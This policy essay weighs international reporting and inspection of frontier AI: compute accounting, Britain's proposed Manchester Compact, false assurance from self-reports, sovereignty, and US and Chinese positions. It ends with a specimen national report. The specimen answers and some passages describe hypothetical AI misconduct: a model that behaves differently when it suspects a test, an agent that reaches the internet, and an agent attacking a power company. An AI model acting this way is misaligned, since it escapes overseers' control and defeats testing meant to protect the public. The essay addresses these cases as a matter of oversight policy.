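
In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect them, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. Of these proposals, this one would give outsiders the most direct access to evidence.

Inspectors might keep accounts of computing power as they do of uranium. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If they run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, the total is

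100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ calculations

The inspectors compare this with the owner's declared training and customer use. But if they only know that the chips ran at between 35% and 45% of capacity, they could be wrong by about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations in either direction. That is enough to train almost four models at 10²⁵ calculations each, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Meters on the chips could reduce the error. Trager and colleagues also suggest exploring a register that gives each chip a unique number, which would help inspectors find missing chips.

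Such accounts could show that somebody had trained an undeclared model, but not that a declared model was safe. They would also miss a stolen copy of a finished model on a few ordinary servers. Inspectors would need much closer access to judge a company's safeguards, and a company with valuable secrets would resist giving it.

If a state refused to cooperate, an agency like the IAEA could only refer the matter to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An IAEA for AI might therefore provide evidence about most countries, but enforcement would be uncertain. It would have no means of enforcement against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, unless they chose to cooperate.

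### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims, two of which concern reporting.

One aim is for governments and the public to learn of the dangers, with developers "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". Another is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The other two are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that the public can trust AI to do good.

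The Compact starts in the right place, because it asks for information from the companies that have it. It also covers incidents as well as general risks. But the wording leaves most of the difficult choices open:

| The wording | What negotiators would have to decide |
|---|---|
| "open about what they know" | Whether this includes unreleased models and failed tests |
| "quick to report incidents" | How many hours, and which incidents |
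| "governments and the public are told" | Whether one government must pass a warning to others |
| "independent experts can check" | Who chooses the experts, and whether a company may refuse them access |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept its handling of the early warnings out of the outside review. That arrangement would satisfy a loose reading. A stricter text would let the experts decide what to examine.

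Britain's planned cyber security law is more exact and would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Compact could adopt the same deadline.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the standards include common tests and a common format for reporting incidents, they could fill one of the largest gaps in all these proposals, even if the Compact turns out to be vague.

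Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. They might not block a voluntary compact, but companies could then ignore it when reporting became expensive.

### False assurance

Critics of self-reporting can fairly argue that a report that shows no problems may do harm if it makes other governments less vigilant. The size of this problem depends on how often a false report would go undetected.

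A developer's report on itself is worth little alone, and much of its value comes from giving outside checkers something to test. Suppose 10 of 100 AI developers have a serious hidden problem. Eight of those 10 submit a clean report, as do the 90 developers without a problem. Eight of the 98 clean reports are therefore false, so a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden problem only from 10% to about 8%. If outside checks catch four of the eight, the chance for the remaining developers with clean reports falls to about 4%.

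Governments could reduce the danger by not combining the answers into a single score, since an average can hide a serious gap, as it does in aviation. An AI report should also distinguish "we tested this and found nothing" from "we did not test this", because a tick box can easily hide the difference.

Supporters of reporting can reply that governments already rely on companies' reassurances, and that a written answer is easier to disprove later. The second point is true if somebody keeps the answers and compares them with what happens.

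### The burden on poorer states

A long reporting form could take scarce officials away from more urgent work. It could also enforce rules that poorer states had little part in writing. According to the World Internet Conference, the UN examined seven main AI governance initiatives and found that only seven of its 193 members took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none.

The obvious answer is to let countries that develop less AI report less. The World Internet Conference wants countries' duties to reflect their development and technical capacity, and ICAO set a precedent by accepting "not applicable" as an answer. A country without a frontier developer could report incidents, explain whom a hospital or bank should call, and leave the rest blank.

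Fournier-Tombs observes that a country with little AI adoption does not have much AI risk. This is a good reason for a short form, but the observation does not hold for every danger. An AI agent can attack a power company in a country that hardly uses AI, and such a country may be the least able to work out what happened. It would benefit from a system that sent it warnings and technical help. As in meningitis reporting, help might also lead the country to send reports it otherwise would not.

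### Sovereignty

Governments may also reject outside scrutiny on principle. In a joint statement from their September 2026 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the G20's innovation ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but left room for them to take part in international talks.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) favours applying each sector's existing rules and limiting new ones to problems that existing law cannot handle. It supports international cooperation only when that cooperation is voluntary. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), all G20 members endorsed the principles. That includes Britain, which announced the Manchester Compact three months later.

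The Star also reports that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The United States had planned to ask for this, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The published text is softer and states a preference for existing regulators without ruling out new ones, which leaves some room for a national office that collects AI incident reports.

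In the G20 statement, ministers also say they want to share information about industrial supply chains voluntarily, so that governments can assess risks accurately and monitor disruptions as they happen. They evidently accept that a country can exchange warnings without giving up its sovereignty. Governments could apply the same reasoning to AI incidents, though the ministers do not do so in the statement.

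Defenders of reporting can also argue that joining a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty. Countries admit ICAO's auditors because they agreed to, and they gain access to one another's airports. This is a good argument, but it cannot persuade a state to join an AI agreement if that state sees no comparable gain from it.

### The American and Chinese positions

The American government has repeatedly rejected global rules for AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios repeated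 the point at the Security Council that week and added that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, Turkey's Anadolu Ajansı reported.

The official texts are a little more flexible than the speeches. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the Carolina Principles, which allow voluntary cooperation, as an American success. In June a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington might therefore accept a voluntary exchange of warnings about AI incidents, but it would almost certainly reject certification by an international body.

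China prefers to work through the UN. At the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, the vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a global governance system with broad consensus, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. In July the Chinese ambassador in Geneva spoke about "bridging AI divides" at the first Global Dialogue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

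But supporting the UN is much easier than letting foreign experts into a Chinese laboratory. Jiang's reported remarks covered standards, intellectual property, open-source models and supply chains, but included no offer to report incidents or accept inspections. China also endorsed the G20's wording on sovereignty, which would give it a convenient reason to refuse.

According to Xinhua, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on the day of Trump's speech that the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks. The American and Chinese governments agree on just enough to do this in a limited form. Both accept discussion and voluntary cooperation, and each would benefit from hearing about an escaped AI agent or a stolen model in the other's territory. They could start with a direct channel for such warnings and let other countries join later.

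### A specimen national report

The form below takes its questions from the strongest parts of the older systems. A government would update it every six months and whenever a company in its country began using a much more capable model. It would also send a separate warning within days of a serious incident. A country without a frontier developer would answer "none" to question 1 and skip questions 2 and 3.

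The answers are for an imaginary country with two frontier developers.

| Question | Specimen answer | Evidence required | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can train frontier AI in your country, and where? | Two companies, with 400,000 advanced chips at five sites | List of sites, chip numbers and electricity use | Chip-exporting countries, from their sales records; inspectors, if the state admits them |
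| 2. Can your officials see companies' test results, and did they do so in the past six months? | Yes. They asked about three new models and received results for two | The law, dated requests and companies' replies | Visiting experts from other governments; the national audit office |
| 3. What dangerous abilities or behaviour did tests find, including in unreleased models, and what remains uncertain? | One unreleased model solved 62 of 200 hacking tasks. It suspected a test in 60% of behaviour tests, so its ordinary behaviour is uncertain | Test settings, full results and records from real use | A foreign testing institute with access to the model |
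| 4. What serious incidents and near misses occurred, and who knew when? | One agent reached the internet. The company knew on 3 March, the government on 4 March and other countries on 6 March | Original alarms, system records and dated messages | Affected organisations abroad; independent investigators; protected whistleblowers |
| 5. What have you fixed since the last report? | One company has isolated its test systems. The other has missed its deadline | Dated proof of each change, and a new test of the fix | An outside audit team; the institute that found the problem |
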